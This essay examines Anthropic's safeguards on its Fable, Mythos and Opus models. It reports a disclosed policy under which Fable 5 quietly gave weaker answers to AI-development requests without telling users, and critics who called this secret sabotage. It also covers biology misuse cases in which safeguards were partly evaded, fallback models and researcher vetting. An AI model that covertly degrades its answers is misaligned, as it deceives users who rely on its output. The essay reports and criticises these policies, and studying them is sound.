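Anthropic told biologists when a weaker model had answered them, so they could ask elsewhere. It initially gave no such notice to people asking about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the Fortune reporter Goldman (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to these requests. The disclosure was a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which the company sets out its safety tests. Anthropic wrote that the weakening was "not visible to the user" and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

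Hiding a block has some value against attackers, who may reword a request if they see it was blocked but may accept a poor answer as the best the model can give. But a hidden block also misleads harmless users, who are nearly all of the people affected. If a developer used hidden limits in medicine, a doctor might act on an answer that the developer had deliberately made worse.

Both Anthropic's opponents and people who normally side with it on safety criticized the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried about the policy's effect on researchers building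 AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic apologized within about a day of the launch and told Fortune it would make the limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It kept the limits themselves, so Fable 5 could still give researchers less help with AI development than it was able to.

The episode also shows how the list of restricted subjects can grow. Anthropic justified the biology block by the danger of a catastrophe, but it restricted the subject of AI development to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. That may serve safety, if those developers are reckless, but it also protects Anthropic's business. The launch safeguards also covered distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers, and the same mix of motives applies there.

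A classifier restricts whole categories, as the law in *Gitlow* did, so users need to know which categories are restricted. Critics found the hidden limits within hours because Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card. Without that disclosure, a user who got a poor answer would probably have blamed the model.

### Five cases on older models

In September, Anthropic published the misuse report that contains the chikungunya case. News coverage such as Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* said the company had blocked or disrupted possible weapons research. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it identified, but its safeguards had stopped only some of the work.

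| Research | What the safeguards did | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya spread more easily | Blocked the grant application | Later edited research outputs |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the researcher to weak models | Mostly clerical |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Did not block it | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloging venom toxins and optimizing them with software | Mostly did not interfere | Helped develop the catalog and the software |
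| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Mostly did not interfere | Helped with the research and its progress reports |

The poxvirus applicants wanted to delete a gene that disables the body's defenses, which should weaken the virus. Knowing what the gene does would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strengthen the virus. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the same molecules could be used to develop paralyzing agents.

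The classifier on these models targeted known biological weapons, so it didn't block either toxin project, even though one researcher told Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. That request is suspicious, but a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished work.

Anthropic found good evidence that scientists linked to state institutions had disguised their locations to use Claude, and that some of their work could make pathogens more dangerous. It did not establish that any of them wanted a weapon. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its judgment. The scientists may not know how others will use their results. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive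 work.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A block based on affiliation alone would have stopped a lot of harmless research.

None of the five cases involved Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so they are not evidence that the Fable 5 block prevented anything. The bird flu case gives the block some indirect support, because safeguards led that researcher to use weaker models.

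### How much the fallback withholds

The poxvirus case is awkward for Anthropic because Opus 5, which wrote the application, also answers when Fable 5's biology classifier triggers. An expert who triggers the classifier therefore loses only the help Fable 5 could give beyond Opus 5's. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and lets it answer such questions. But Anthropic had also stopped Opus 5 from helping with the most dangerous requests, so a fallback did not guarantee an answer.

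Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, works much the same way. Many biology questions still go to Opus 5, and businesses that build products on the model have to configure the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also reports scores for designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common step in drug development. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic introduced in September for a small set of vetted organizations, scored 79.1.

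Protein design does not measure how well a model could help someone make a pathogen. Still, if Anthropic's ordinary models catch up with its restricted ones this quickly, it must either extend the restrictions to them or give the public abilities it recently withheld. It seems to be extending the restrictions. Opus 5.5 refused the saponin question that Opus 5 had answered, and scientists can now request looser biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as on Mythos.

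### Checking the scientist instead of the question

Anthropic's remedy is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved researchers access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic argues that the toxin cases make such a program necessary because no classifier could reliably have distinguished a painkiller project from a weapons project.

Suppose 50,000 of the ten million people in the earlier example are professional biologists who need help with the blocked subjects. If Anthropic approves all of them and mistakenly approves one of the ten attackers, the biologists regain the help they lost, and nine attackers remain restricted. Opening the same subjects to everyone would help all ten attackers. Vetting therefore looks much better than a permanent block or no block, provided the checks work about that well.

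However, the attacker who passes may be the most dangerous of the ten, because someone who can satisfy a verification program probably has scientific training, a laboratory and colleagues who can vouch for them. Vetting is good at excluding amateurs but less good at detecting experts with a hidden purpose. The bird flu researcher had what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Biopreparat's scientists would also have had real credentials, and many could have described their purpose honestly and still been wrong about it.

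It also cannot guarantee who is using an approved account. The account behind the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a reseller could get or buy a verified account, it could offer the same service with fewer restrictions. Anthropic therefore has to keep monitoring users after it approves them. It requires 30 days of data retention by default for Mythos models, but has let some cybersecurity customers keep existing no-retention agreements for Mythos 5.2 until it can offer another form of monitoring.

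Legitimate researchers have had to wait. At the June launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks, but it first reported enrolling participants on August 27, eleven weeks later. That same day, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions but kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models. Anthropic's own staff were already using the restricted technology. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results they obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while the company's most capable model still blocked such research for the public.

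The verification program was still invite-only in early September, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. By November researchers could apply to it themselves. Scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude presumably cannot qualify, however peaceful their work, and students and independent researchers may find it harder than drug company employees to prove who they are. IntuitionLabs also advised laboratories to record exactly which model had answered and every fallback. This is sensible because a fallback in the middle of an analysis means that two different models produced the results.

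Anthropic originally planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers. It now describes a more permissive set of safeguards for them instead, which suggests that even verified scientists will have some requests blocked. Blocking the few procedures that could directly help cause an epidemic is a reasonable precaution against mistakes in vetting, and it would not affect most drug and vaccine research if Anthropic kept the list of blocked procedures short.
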